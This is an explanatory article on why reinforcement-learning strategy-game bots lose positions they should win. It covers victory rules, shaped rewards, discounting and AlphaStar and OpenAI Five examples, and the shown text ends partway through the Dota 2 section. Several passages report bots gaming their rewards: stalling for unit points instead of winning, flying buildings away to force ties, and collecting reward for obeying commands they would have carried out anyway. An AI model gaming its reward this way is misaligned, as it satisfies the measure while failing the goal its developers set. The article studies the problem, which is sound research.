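# Why game bots trained by reinforcement learning lose positions they should win

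## How a strategy game is won and how a bot learns to play it

In a real-time strategy computer game, players gather resources, build bases and command armies at the same time, without taking turns. Researchers have studied StarCraft II, which Blizzard Entertainment released in 2010, more than any other such game in recent years. A bot is a program that plays in place of a person. Since the late 2010s, several research groups have built bots by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error in which behaviour that earns more reward becomes more likely. The best of these bots have beaten professional players, but they have also lost games in ways that look odd to anyone who plays. A bot can win its fights, hold the larger army and still lose, because the winner is decided by something else, such as whose buildings are still standing.

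In a typical match, as Robertson and Watson (2014) describe it in *A Review of Real-Time Strategy Game AI*, two players start with a few units and buildings at different places on a map. Workers gather resources, which the player spends on more workers, buildings and soldiers. Some buildings unlock better soldiers and upgrades. Each player sees only a small area around their own units. The rest of the map is hidden, which players call the fog of war, so a player has to send a unit to see what the opponent is doing.

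Controlling a fight and directing a whole game are different skills, and they involve decisions at different intervals. Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues estimate in *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft* that in the original StarCraft of 1998, a player changes a single unit's action about every second, a group's movements about every 30 seconds, and strategy about every three minutes. Players call the quick control of units micro, which keeps units alive longer when done well. They call running the economy and producing new units macro, and the player who does this better usually has the larger army.

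Both produce a material lead, which means having more units than the opponent or more expensive ones. Spectators also use material to judge who is ahead. DeepMind (2019), the company that built the StarCraft II bot AlphaStar, published a picture of one of the bot's matches with an overlay that shows AlphaStar ahead in supply (how much of the population limit a player's units take up), minerals and army size. These are sensible things to watch because a player who leads in all of them nearly always wins, but leading in them does not itself end the game.

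### What ends a game

Robertson and Watson write that a match in most real-time strategy games ends when one side has destroyed all of the other's buildings. Wayward Strategy's *Winning in RTS* (2023) explains that if the winner had to destroy everything the opponent owns, they would have to search the whole map for one last soldier, which players hate. Designers therefore require the winner to destroy only certain things. Buildings are a common choice, and a player who has none left loses, however large their army is.

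StarCraft II follows this pattern. To win, a team must destroy every building the enemy has made, according to a guide by Tespa, an organiser of college leagues. Three complications matter for what follows.

People rarely play to the last building. They surrender once they see that they cannot win, and a surrender counts like any other defeat.

Buildings can also be hard to reach. A player of the Terran race, one of the game's three, can lift some buildings off the ground and fly them to a far corner. Any player can put up a cheap building where the opponent is unlikely to look.

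A game can also end with no winner. According to the StarCraft Wiki, Patch 1.2.0 introduced a stalemate rule under which the game is a tie for all remaining players if nobody has had any income, produced anything or destroyed a structure for three straight minutes. Motherboard's *Rare Draw in StarCraft II Championships Match Stuns Viewers* reports that the three-minute timer ended a match between Choi "Polt" Seong Hun and Alexey "Strange" Solyakov in a draw when Strange seemed to be seconds from victory. Strange then lost the rematch.

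Three other games come up often in research on learned bots, and their rules are importantly different from this one's. In Dota 2, two teams of five players compete, and each player controls one hero. OpenAI trained a bot called OpenAI Five to play it. microRTS is a simplified strategy game made for experiments. Generals.io is a browser game played on a grid, where armies are numbers that move from square to square.

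| Game | A side loses when | A large army with nothing else left |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | its last building falls | has lost |
| Dota 2 | its Ancient, the main building of its base, falls | has lost |
| microRTS | it has neither units nor buildings left | plays on |
| Generals.io | an enemy captures its general, a single square | has lost |

In microRTS, a player with a surviving army stays in the game even after losing every building, so nobody can lose with the larger army still on the field. A microRTS bot can still waste a lead, for example by letting the clock run out for a draw, but losing with the larger army requires a rule like those in the other three rows. The harshest is in Generals.io, where a player with ten times the opponent's soldiers loses at once if a small column slips past and takes their badly guarded general.

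### How a bot learns

Reinforcement learning cuts a game into steps. Liu (2021), in *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, gives the standard form. At step t the bot is in some state, it picks an action, and the game returns a reward r_t and moves on to the next state. The trained function that maps what the bot observes to what it does is the policy. In the bots at issue here the policy is a neural network, and it usually gives each possible action a probability. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return from step t is

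G_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …

The discount factor γ is a number at or just below 1. A reward is multiplied by γ for each step of delay, so if γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37% of its full value. The delay that reduces a reward to about this fraction is called the reward horizon, and it is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. StarCraft II advances 22.4 steps a second in real time, so for a bot that decided at every step, a discount factor of 0.99 would give a horizon of about four and a half seconds. A horizon of ten minutes would need a factor of about 0.99993. This small difference in γ determines whether the end of the game has much weight in what the bot learns about the beginning.

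Most such bots train a value function alongside the policy to estimate the future reward from a given situation. If the bot receives a reward of 1 for winning and nothing otherwise, then without discounting the value is its estimated chance of winning. After a stretch of play, the training procedure compares what happened with what the value function predicted. It makes the actions in that stretch more likely if things went better than predicted, and less likely if they went worse. So when the value function misjudges a position, the policy also learns from that misjudgement.

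A bot's developers must decide what to reward. A sparse reward comes only with the final result. It reflects the aim of the game but gives the bot little to learn from, since it is a single number for a match that, by the estimate of Ontañón and colleagues, typically lasts 25 minutes, or 36,000 frames, in the original StarCraft. Developers therefore often add a shaped reward for events along the way, such as making or killing a unit. Robertson and Watson, writing before the large successes, observed that researchers seldom applied reinforcement learning to strategy and instead used it for small fights. They thought this was probably because the problem was so large and the reward so delayed. Even small fights were hard. A system that Shantia, Begue and Wiering built in 2011 learned to beat StarCraft's built-in script on average with three units on each side, but no version of it did so with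 six.

Computing power changed much of this, and so did self-play, in which a bot trains against current or earlier copies of itself. Self-play supplies an opponent of the right strength at every stage and as many games as the hardware can run, but the bot meets only the situations that its copies happen to produce. Developers can widen this range. *Take That, Humans*, a news item on AlphaStar, reports that the bot first learned to imitate human games, which was enough to beat roughly 84 percent of human players, and then trained in a league that included agents used solely to exploit weaknesses in the others.

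None of these steps involves planning, in the sense of choosing an action by comparing the predicted later consequences of several. The classic way to plan in a game is tree search, in which the program plays out possible moves and replies and compares the resulting positions. Chess programs do this, and so did AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Tree search is harder in StarCraft because a player can give orders to every unit at once. Ontañón and colleagues estimate that there are about 35 options per move in chess and between 10^50 and 10^200 in StarCraft. Time is also limited. Robertson and Watson report that a search for StarCraft fights written by Churchill, Saffidine and Buro could handle at most eight units a side within the limit of five milliseconds per frame.

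A classic search program plays out moves using a built-in copy of the rules, so it can recognise when a game in its calculations has ended and who won. Some newer programs search with a learned model of the game and can do without that copy. A bot that consists of a policy and a value function, without search, doesn't need the rules either, and it usually isn't given the victory rule in any form. It may observe every building on the screen and each one's remaining health, but nothing in its input indicates that buildings decide the match. The game program applies the victory rule and, at the end of each match, sends the bot a number that represents a win or a loss. The bot can learn about the rule only from the pattern of those numbers.

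A bot can learn the wrong lesson from that pattern. Suppose that in 99 of every 100 training games the side with the larger army also destroys the last building. A policy that amounts to "grow the army and kill theirs" would then collect almost the same reward as a policy that fits the real rule, because their results would differ only in the hundredth game. That game may be a base race, a phase in which both armies attack the enemy's base and neither defends its own. Base races seem to be uncommon among people too; a player in the forum thread *Draw rules in Brood War* (2018) calls them very rare, though this is one player's impression of the original StarCraft. If the loser usually surrenders, a bot that starts by imitating people also sees many won positions but few games in which the last building is destroyed.

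Liu argues that a person who knows several rules of a game can deduce useful tricks from them, while AlphaStar could use only what it had learned from human games or come across in its own training. In his example, AlphaStar played Terran, and its opponent had spread creep, a living ground cover on which Terran players cannot build, over the spot where AlphaStar would have put its second base. Starting around the tenth minute, AlphaStar repeatedly ordered buildings there for about five minutes, and every order failed.

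### A base race in numbers

The following invented game shows how a larger army can lose the game without losing a fight.

The bot has 40 units and 5 buildings, and the opponent has 12 of each. Every unit has 100 hit points and deals 10 points of damage a second, and every building has 1,000 hit points. The two armies miss each other on the way across the map and start shooting at buildings at the same moment. Neither side builds anything new.

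The opponent's 12 buildings have 12,000 hit points in total, and the bot's 40 units deal 400 damage a second, so the bot needs 30 seconds of shooting to destroy them. One building is hidden, and finding it takes another 20 seconds, so the bot would finish at second 50. The opponent's 12 units deal 120 damage a second to the bot's buildings, which have 5,000 hit points in total, and finish just before second 42. The bot loses at that moment, even though it has destroyed 11 of the 12 buildings and all 40 of its units are alive.

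Now suppose the bot sends 15 units home at the start. The walk takes 15 seconds, in which the raiders deal 1,800 damage, destroying one building and nearly destroying a second. If the raiders keep shooting at buildings after the defenders arrive, the 15 defenders, dealing 150 damage a second, kill all 12 raiders in eight seconds. The raiders can add at most 960 damage in that time, for a total of 2,760 out of 5,000. If the raiders fight the defenders instead, they still lose. Under Lanchester's square law, a textbook model in which each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it, about √(15² − 12²) = 9 defenders survive. Meanwhile, the other 25 units keep attacking the opponent's base, dealing 250 damage a second. They need 48 seconds of shooting and the same 20 seconds of searching, so they win after 68 seconds.

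The better plan slows the attack by 18 seconds, and for a while it looks worse by every count of damage done. If the raiders keep shooting at buildings to the end, the 15 units must leave by about second 18 to be sure of arriving in time. At that point the bot has destroyed seven buildings and lost two. It appears to be winning from everything on the screen, and the only reason to turn back is what will happen 24 seconds later.

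An easier option for the bot is to construct a sixth building. The opponent would need another 8.3 seconds of shooting to destroy it, which alone would make the race a tie. If the building were also out of the opponent's sight, the bot would win.

### The game on record

One documented game is similar to this one. DeepMind released replays of AlphaStar's anonymous games against people on the public ladder, and Liu went through the 90 played by the final version, 30 for each race. He describes one in which, late in the game, AlphaStar had a population of 135 and its human opponent had 38. The human sent troops into AlphaStar's base while AlphaStar's troops were attacking his. The human had fewer soldiers but destroyed buildings faster, and he took care to keep AlphaStar from finding his remaining ones. AlphaStar's soldiers wandered around the map. It did not put up a hidden building of its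 own, and it lost.

Liu doesn't number this game in that passage, but it matches one entry in his list of replays, game 26 of the agent that played Zerg, the insect-like race. The agent lost that game to a Terran player in the Master league. Liu notes there that AlphaStar had more troops but lost because its buildings were destroyed first.

Anyone with the replay can check the course of the game. Population includes workers, so 135 against 38 is not the ratio of the two armies. Liu concludes that AlphaStar had not learned the victory rule and could not plan in such a situation. Both may be true, but the replay can't confirm either, because it shows only what the bot did, not what its value function estimated or what its policy would have done had it found the buildings. If the game was indeed number 26, the opponent's buildings could fly, which would have made the search awkward for any player.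 Liu's paper is a single-author preprint, and no second account of the game, by a professional player or anyone else, has been found.

Human players lose this way too. In the December 2010 forum thread *Stalemate detection counter example*, a Terran player describes a two-against-two game that had turned into a base race. His opponents had eight of the heavy walkers called Thors when he had no army. He flew his buildings away and hid them, secretly trained a few soldiers at a time, and destroyed the enemy base piece by piece until the last opponent gave up. So losing a base race doesn't by itself show that something is wrong with a bot's training. AlphaStar's game is suspicious because of the wandering, and because AlphaStar didn't take the cheap precaution of hiding a building when it had plenty to spend.

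The rest of the evidence is weaker. By Liu's list, AlphaStar lost 29 of the 90 games, and he describes only one of those losses as a base race. He thinks the human might have won another game, which AlphaStar won as Protoss, the third race, by starting a base race. Game 27 of the Zerg agent is similar. The opponent had blocked the way into his base with buildings, and AlphaStar had the advantage in the middle of the game but never attacked, and lost. Liu's explanation is that the bot did not know where the enemy's base was, which is a problem with scouting rather than with the victory rule.

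An anonymous poster in the forum thread *AlphaStar paper is out* remembers a game in which AlphaStar destroyed two of a beaten Protoss player's bases, then withdrew and left another standing, as if waiting for the player to quit. We would expect this from a bot trained on games that end in surrender. But the post gives no game number or result, and is very weak evidence on its own.

Tournaments between StarCraft bots provide little evidence about why bots trained by reinforcement learning lose positions they should win. TU Dortmund's *CIG 2010/2011 StarCraft RTS AI Competition (Track B)* gives the objective as destroying all enemy buildings, so a bot in a winning position could have lost a base race there. But Liu notes that most StarCraft bots are hand-written state machines and heuristic searches. Their programmers could write the victory rule into the code, so if one of these bots lost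 a base race, the loss would point to a gap in its code.

So there is one documented game of the exact kind, with one man's reading of it. Several different faults could have produced it, and they would call for different repairs. In terms of the constructed game, the candidates are:

- The reward. Training paid for units and kills as well as for victory, and an attack with all 40 units earns more of that pay.
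- The reach of the reward in time. Discounting has shrunk the defeat at second 42 so far that it hardly counts at second 18, when the 15 units would have to leave.
- The situations met in training. Self-play produced few base races, or none in which the larger army lost.
- The estimate of who is winning. The value function takes 40 units against 12 for a won game, and gives the policy no cause to change course.
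- The absence of planning. Nothing in the bot works out where each of the two plans leads and compares the results.

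## Rewards that pay for units instead of victory

When a bot has the larger army and still loses, the most direct explanation is that its developers rewarded it for building the army. In much of this research, the bot earns points for making soldiers, attacking or mining, as well as for winning. In experiments, some bots piled up these points and never finished a game, while others played worse without them.

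### Why a win alone teaches so little

An untrained bot gives random orders, which rarely win a full strategy game. *Action Guidance* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) uses the game microRTS on a 10-by-10 board. By the paper's formula, the bot chose at each step from about 92 million combinations of unit, order and target, many of them invalid. To attack anything, it had to make a long series of moves in the right direction and then choose an attack.

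In Huang and Ontañón's easiest task, the bot received one point for each attack it made and no other reward. Over ten training runs it averaged 3.3 points with a spread of 5.0, which suggests that the bot found the enemy in a few runs and never did in the others. When the researchers added a small reward for getting closer to the enemy base, the average rose to 10 points with no spread.

Without any reward, the training procedure cannot favor one action over another. Even after a win, it must still determine which of several thousand actions deserve credit. A shaped reward helps with both problems because it comes soon after the useful action. But the bot may learn to collect the shaped reward and neglect the aim behind it. In Huang and Ontañón's chess example, a program that earns a point for every captured piece might learn to take as many pieces as possible and still lose.

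### How delay can pay better than victory

In *Gym-μRTS* (2021), Huang, Ontañón and colleagues published the weights of a shaped reward for microRTS, which they picked by hand with very little tuning. The bot gets 10 points for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. It also gets 4 points for each combat unit it makes, 1 for each worker, resource harvested or attack ordered, and 0.2 for each building. They compare this reward to the one OpenAI used for its Dota 2 bot, and note that under both a bot can gain more from other good behaviour than from winning outright.

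Suppose the bot can either end the game at once or first make five combat units, one every 20 steps, and end the game at step 100.

| What the bot does | Points without discounting | Points with a discount factor of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Wins at once | 10 | 10 |
| Makes five units, then wins at step 100 | 30 | 15.1 |
| Makes five units, then lets the game run out for a draw | 20 | 11.4 |

Discounting reduces the advantage of waiting, but even a draw with five new soldiers gives more reward than an immediate win, so a bot that stalls here is correctly maximizing its reward.

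The obvious remedy is a larger reward for winning. In this example, any win reward above about 18 points makes the immediate win the best choice. Huang and colleagues avoided very large win rewards because, by anecdotal accounts, they can make reinforcement learning work worse.

Despite its reward, the developers' best bot could beat all 13 microRTS bots in their test pool on the one map they used, after about 60 hours of training on a single machine. They had trained four copies of each design and kept the one with the best record of wins and losses. This selected for victory itself, and would have weeded out a copy that mostly stalled.

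### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a form of shaped reward that cannot make stalling the best policy if it wasn't already. Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, used it to train a bot for Generals.io. They write the new reward for a move from state s to state s' as

r' = r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Here r is the original reward for winning or losing, γ is the discount factor, and Φ is the potential, a number the developer assigns to every state, such as 4 points for each living combat unit. The bot then gains points when it makes a unit and loses those points when the unit dies.

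To see why this leaves the best policy alone, add up the extra reward over a whole game, discounting as usual. The first step contributes γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0), and the second, after discounting, γ²Φ(s_2) − γΦ(s_1). The two terms with s_1 cancel. The same happens at every later step, and over a game of T steps only this is left:

γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

If the developer sets Φ to zero when the game ends, the first term also becomes zero. The remaining term depends only on the starting position, so it shifts every policy's total by the same amount and doesn't change how the policies rank.

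In the example with five soldiers, Φ starts at zero because the bot has no combat units yet. The bot gains almost 4 points for each unit it makes, then loses 0.04 points per unit at every step it keeps them and the rest when the game ends, so the extra reward adds up to zero. Winning at step 100 is worth 3.7 points and winning immediately is worth 10, so the bot has no reason to wait.

If a developer forgets to set the potential Φ to zero in the final state, a bot that loses with 40 soldiers alive keeps a bonus for all 40.

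Even when the developer does everything right, the guarantee covers only the best possible policy. Training still has to find that policy, and one that is wrong in one game out of a hundred is almost as good. The formula also keeps the original discount factor, so a defeat still carries almost no weight in decisions made ten minutes earlier.

The new reward also changes the value function, since the correct value of a state is now its old value minus Φ. A network whose estimates start near zero therefore starts out as if Φ were the true value of every position. If the bot has 40 units against 12 but is about to lose a base race, Φ is high and the network has to learn a large negative correction. It can learn this only from games in which such positions come up, so the early preference for material probably lasts longest in rare situations, though none of the experiments below tested this.

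### Counting units and buildings

In 2011, Burr tried a reward based only on material in *Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft*, a two-person project for the original StarCraft. The project replaced the part of UAlbertaBot, a hand-written bot from the University of Alberta, that decided what to produce. The new part chose among four kinds of unit, while the old code still controlled the fights. The reward was the number of the bot's units and buildings minus the number of the enemy's. To count the enemy's, Burr had to switch on a cheat that removed the fog of war.

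Burr noted that the reward encouraged the bot to make more workers than it needed, because workers counted as much as soldiers even though they are cheap and fight badly. He suggested giving workers a lower weight, adding a bonus for winning, or both.

The reward also favored winning only weakly. The bot's average reward was 37 in games it won and 30.6 in games it lost. One version, which used a simple table instead of neural networks, won 97% of its games in one experiment by building the cheapest fighting unit as quickly as possible, but its average reward was low because its games ended before it had built much.

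Burr's bots won more often with practice, even though their average reward did not rise. The reward's contribution is unclear. At the start of each game, the bot sent a worker to harass the enemy's workers, and the bot won almost immediately if they chased this worker for more than about 45 seconds. Burr thought this distraction influenced the result more than anything else.

Measured by his reward, the bot in the base race described earlier improves its position by losing. It starts with 40 units and 5 buildings against the opponent's 12 of each, a count of +21. When its last building falls, it still has 40 units and the opponent has 12 units and one building, so the count is +27.

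But if the bot sends 15 units home at the start and the raiders keep shooting at buildings, the bot has 40 units and three buildings at second 42, when the all-out attack would have lost the game. The opponent has no units and two buildings, so the count is +41. Burr's reward therefore ranks the two plans correctly here, although it has no term for victory.

Rewarding damage has a less clear effect. After 27.5 seconds, the attack with all 40 units has dealt 11,000 points of damage, and the plan with 15 defenders about 8,100. By the end of each game, the attack's total is still 11,000, while the plan with defenders has reached 13,200. A reward for damage therefore favours the attack, which loses, only if the bot gives the first half minute much more weight than what follows. A bad reward and a short horizon can together lead the bot to choose the losing plan when neither would do so alone.

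### Bots that mined and bots that flew away

DeepMind and Blizzard compared the two kinds of reward directly when they opened StarCraft II to researchers. In *StarCraft II*, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) trained bots on the full game against its easiest built-in opponent. Both sides played Terran on a single map, and a game that lasted 30 minutes counted as a tie.

Some bots were rewarded only for the result, with 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. The others were rewarded for changes in the Blizzard score, which players see after a game. This score adds up a player's current resources, the upgrades they have researched, and the units and buildings they have or are making. Vinyals and colleagues tried three network designs and ran 100 experiments for each method with different training settings. Each experiment lasted 600 million steps. At eight game frames per step, each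 experiment covered nearly seven years of play at normal tournament speed.

None of the bots learned to win a single game.

Most of the bots trained on the score kept their first workers mining and built nothing. The way the score is calculated explains much of this. Mining always raises the score, while spending minerals on a soldier leaves it unchanged, because the soldier counts for as much as the minerals did. If the soldier later dies, the score drops. A bot therefore risks points by building an army, and has no reason to do so unless it has learned that without one it will eventually lose everything else.

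The reward was only part of the problem, because the training method was also weak. Most of these bots made no additional workers, even though more workers would have mined more minerals and raised the score they were trained on. Vinyals and colleagues saw the same failure in a small practice game that rewarded only gathering resources, where just one of their network designs, at its best, learned to make more workers. A better method with the same reward might have produced a richer economy.

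The most successful bot trained on the game's result avoided constant losses by lifting its Terran buildings off the ground and moving them out of the enemy's range. The easy opponent then had trouble finishing the game within 30 minutes, and the bot got a reward of 0 instead of −1.

The bots learned very different things about the victory rule from the two rewards. The score has no entry for winning, so a bot trained on it could at most learn that losing buildings lowers the score. The bot with the flying buildings behaved as if it had learned half of the rule, that a player with a building left has not lost. It may have learned only that lifting off tends to be followed by fewer defeats, but in this game the two are nearly equivalent. It could not learn the other half of the rule, that the enemy loses when their buildings are gone, because it had no wins to learn from.

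This very weak bot took the precaution that AlphaStar omitted in the base race Liu describes. A likely reason is that the weak bot often faced losing all its buildings, while AlphaStar seldom did. A reward for the result can teach a bot part of the rule if that part often decides the bot's games.

### Learning from the result with a paid guide

Huang and Ontañón looked for a way to use shaped reward early in training without letting it determine what the bot finally learns. They trained two bots on the same games: a guide that learned from the shaped reward, and a main bot that learned only from the true reward. The guide chose 95% of the actions at first. Its share then fell, to zero in most versions, as the main bot took over. The training formula corrected for the main bot learning from actions it did not choose.

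They tested this on three microRTS tasks, with ten training runs each. The true reward is a point for each attack in one task and a point for each combat unit in another. In the hardest task, it is the result of a full game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) against an opponent that acts mostly at random. The table shows the average true reward and its spread. "Skipping" means the bot ignores batches of play that contained no reward.

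| Training | Attack | Make combat units | Win the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward only | 3.30 ± 5.04 | 0.00 ± 0.01 | −0.07 ± 0.03 |
| Shaped reward | 10.00 ± 0.00 | 9.57 ± 0.30 | 0.08 ± 0.17 |
| Guide, slow handover | 11.00 ± 0.00 | 8.31 ± 2.62 | 0.11 ± 0.35 |
| Guide, slow handover, skipping | 11.00 ± 0.01 | 6.96 ± 4.04 | 0.52 ± 0.35 |
| Guide, quick handover, skipping | 11.00 ± 0.00 | 9.48 ± 0.51 | −0.05 ± 0.03 |

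As the last column shows, the bots trained on shaped reward averaged only 0.08 against a very weak opponent. Since such an opponent seldom wins, most of their games were presumably draws. Their reward gave 5 points for a win and 7 for each combat unit, so a single soldier earned more than winning the game. In Huang and Ontañón's example, a bot trained this way had built workers, barracks and soldiers but had still not won at time step 6,000, whereas a guided bot was about to win at step 440.

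The same distortion appears on a smaller scale in the task of making combat units. The bots with shaped reward harvested every resource on the map before making soldiers, apparently because harvesting was the easiest way to collect points. In the example games, the bot with shaped reward had three soldiers at step 1,410, while a guided bot had three at step 890. Huang and Ontañón point out that an early attack would have caught the harvesting bot without an army.

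Guidance does not reliably solve the problem. With the quick handover, the bots did well in the two easier tasks but learned nothing useful in the full game. With the slow handover, skipping raised the average from 0.11 to 0.52 in the full game but lowered it for making soldiers. The spreads are large, and beating a random opponent on a tiny board is easy. Even so, the bots in the middle rows learned to win full games although their own reward depended only on the result.

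### When the result alone was enough

*ELF* (Tian, Gong and colleagues, 2017) describes a bot that a Facebook team trained without shaped reward. The bot played Mini-RTS, a small real-time strategy game built by the team, in which players try to destroy the enemy's base under fog of war. It received 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the game ended. It won 68.4% of its games against a scripted opponent that builds five tanks and attacks, and 63.6% against another that harasses and retreats. One human tester won 90% and 50% of 20 games against these scripts, respectively, so they were beatable but not trivial.

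The setting explains most of this success. The bot chose among nine general orders, such as building a barracks or attacking, and fixed code carried them out. It made about 80 decisions in an average game and knew where the enemy base was. Early in training, a scripted player handled the opening moves before the bot took over, though the bot did nearly as well against the tank-building script without this help (66.0%).

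With so few choices, a player that picked its orders at random won 24.2% of its games against one script and 25.9% against the other. An untrained bot that wins about a quarter of its games has plenty of wins to learn from, whereas the StarCraft II bots of the same year had almost none.

One of the nine orders sends all troops to attack the opponent's base. The bot had to learn when to give this order, but it did not have to discover that it should destroy the base. Because Tian and colleagues had built this goal into the actions, they could leave it out of the reward.

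Rewarding the bot for the result also did not prepare it for unfamiliar opponents. The version that trained against the tank builder won only 26.6% of its games against the harassing script.

### Shaped reward in recent microRTS bots

Shaped reward is still in use. In *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026) give their microRTS bot 10 points for a win, 0.6 for each attack order on an enemy and 0.5 for each soldier it orders. These weights are safer than those from 2021. With a discount factor of 0.99, the five soldiers in the earlier example would add 1.4 points, while delaying the win would lose 6.3. But before discounting, 17 attack orders still earn more than a win, even if they do no damage. Leenders and colleagues acknowledge that a policy that earns more reward may not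 win more often.

One of their tests shows that the number of soldiers can be a poor guide to who will win. Their bot accepts commands, such as which type of soldier to make, and the reward is 0.5 for either a light or a heavy unit. They started games from the same positions against CoacAI, the hand-written winner of the 2020 microRTS competition, and changed only this command. The bot won all eight games with light units and lost all eight with heavy units.

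They also rewarded the bot for obeying commands. By their criterion, it carried out the command to attack 79% of the time, but a comparison of games with and without the command showed no measurable difference in how far the army advanced. The bot mostly received the command when its army was already well placed to meet the criterion, so it collected the reward for doing what it would have done anyway.

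The complete system won 34% of its decided games against RAISocketAI, a bot trained by reinforcement learning that won the 2023 competition. A plain version with the same game reward won 1%. Each figure comes from a single training run. The game reward can't explain the difference, which Leenders and colleagues attribute to training with commands.

*InnateCoder* (2025) describes a system that plays this game with readable programs instead of neural networks, and learns them through self-play. Its programs won more than 70% of their matches against networks trained for the same 300 million steps with the tools of Huang and colleagues. The two approaches differ in too many ways for this result to count against shaped reward in particular.

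### The Generals.io agent

Straka and Schmid's bot for Generals.io is the strongest one here, and its reward follows the potential formula. The original reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The potential compares the two players' land, armies and castles (squares that produce a soldier every turn), with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Each comparison uses the logarithm of the ratio, so going from an army equal to the enemy's to one twice as large is rewarded as much as going from twice to four times as large.

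The bot first learned to imitate human play from 16,320 games that each had at least one highly rated player. It then trained by self-play for 36 hours on a single graphics processor. In 4,700 games against people, it ranked among the top 25 players, but it won about 10% of its games against the top five. It also won 54.8% of 529 games against Human.exe, a hand-written bot that had been the best until then.

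In Generals.io, the bot trained on the result alone seems to have respected the victory rule less well than the bot trained with the potential, contrary to what the experiments so far might suggest. It quickly settled into gathering an army and attacking, and experienced players who defended well could fend it off. The bot trained with the potential built up its advantage more patiently, avoided unnecessary risks, and won 71.9% of its games against the other version.

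The bot had clearly learned that capturing a general ends the game. Straka and Schmid report that it is good at finding the enemy's general and often sets up small islands of its own squares inside enemy territory, from which it launches surprise attacks. Every finished game of Generals.io ends with the capture of a general, so the training games included many examples of it, whereas most StarCraft games between people end in surrender.

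The bot still fails in a few games. It sometimes gets stuck in dead ends between mountains, which Straka and Schmid attribute to the lack of look-ahead and the network's inability to calculate distances. It can also get stuck in a single kind of activity. In one replay, it starts capturing castles and doesn't react when it is attacked.

The potential may explain the castle game, since it gives castles the largest weight and has no term for the safety of the general. Suppose each player holds one castle and the bot has 150 soldiers, then loses 45 of them capturing a second castle. Its castle ratio doubles and its army shrinks by 30%, but the potential rises because the gain from the castle is about two and a half times the loss from the army. The bot therefore gets an immediate reward for taking a castle, even if its general is about to be captured.

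Under the formula, the defeat would cancel this reward, but the bot receives the reward on the next move and the defeat comes several moves later. The bot will turn back only if its value function already predicts the defeat when the castle is within reach. No one has trained the same bot with a lower weight on castles to see whether the mistake goes away.

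## How far ahead the reward reaches: the Dota 2 defeats of 2018

OpenAI's Dota 2 bot, OpenAI Five, lost two games against top players in August 2018, although it had more kills than its opponents in the first. An OpenAI engineer gave the limited reach of a discounted reward as one reason for the losses. Eight months later, a newer version of the bot beat the world champions. OpenAI published much of what it changed in between, so readers can check how far the engineer's explanation holds.

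### Five copies of one network

A separate copy of the same neural network controls each of the team's five heroes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that each copy receives about 16,000 numbers that describe the game. These numbers are nearly the same for all five copies, apart from an input that indicates which hero the copy controls. The network picks one of 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions, depending on the hero. Hand-written code buys the items and steers the courier, a unit that carries items from the shop to the heroes.

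The bot learned by self-play, with 80% of its training games against itself and 20% against older versions. It started from random parameters and used neither human games nor search (OpenAI, June 2018).

Berner and colleagues call winning the bot's ultimate goal, but most entries in its reward are for other things. These are the main weights:

| Event | Points | Who receives them |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | every hero on the team |
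| Taking the enemy Ancient from full health to zero | 5 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | every hero on the team |
| Gaining 1,000 gold | 6 | one hero |
| Gaining 1,000 experience | 2 | one hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6, plus points for the gold and experience gained | one hero |
| Dying | −1 | one hero |

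The researchers gave kills a negative weight to reduce their total reward, because each kill already brings a lot of gold and experience.

OpenAI adjusted the points in three ways. It subtracted the enemy heroes' average reward from each hero's reward, so one team's gain was the other's loss. It also had teammates share points, with each hero mostly keeping its own early in training and all five splitting them equally by the end. Finally, it multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, because heroes grow so strong that the late game would otherwise supply most of the points. After 30 minutes, destroying a barracks earned only 1.3 points, while a win still earned 5.

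This reward gives many points for buildings, so a bot trained on it had good reason to attack and defend them. Berner and colleagues loosely modelled the reward on the potential formula, but it lacks that formula's guarantee. For example, a hero that loses its gold keeps the points it received for earning that gold.

### Fourteen minutes

Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second and OpenAI Five acts on every fourth frame. That makes 7.5 decisions a second, or 256 in 34 seconds. With T for the time between two decisions (0.133 seconds), the reward horizon in game time is

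H = T / (1 − γ)

Over the course of training, Berner and colleagues raised H from 60 seconds to 840 seconds, or 14 minutes. Solving for the discount factor gives γ = 1 − 1/6300, about 0.99984. A win 45 minutes away is 20,250 decisions away, so what remains of its weight is

(1 − 1/6300)^20,250 ≈ e^(−3.21) ≈ 0.04

or 4%. At the start of such a game, the 5 points for winning therefore count for 0.2. If one hero dies in the opening seconds and the team shares its rewards equally, each hero also loses 0.2 points.

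The next table shows how strongly this depends on the horizon. Rerun is a second bot that OpenAI trained from scratch in 2019 to check its methods.

| Reward horizon | Where OpenAI used it | Weight of a win 10 minutes away | Weight of a win 45 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | starting point of an experiment on horizons | 3.6% | 0.00003% |
| 6 minutes | Rerun, at its longest | 19% | 0.06% |
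| 7.4 minutes | the bot of June 2018 | 26% | 0.2% |
| 14 minutes | OpenAI Five, at its longest | 49% | 4% |
| 60 minutes | an experiment that rewarded only the result | 85% | 47% |

Berner and colleagues do not say when they lengthened the horizon to 14 minutes, so the horizon in August 2018 is somewhat uncertain. In its June post, OpenAI gave a discount factor of 0.9997 for an earlier training run and described it as a half-life of five minutes, meaning that a reward five minutes away counts half as much as an immediate one. This corresponds to the 7.4-minute horizon in the table. That was already very long for the field, since the longest half-life among the earlier papers OpenAI cited was 46 seconds.

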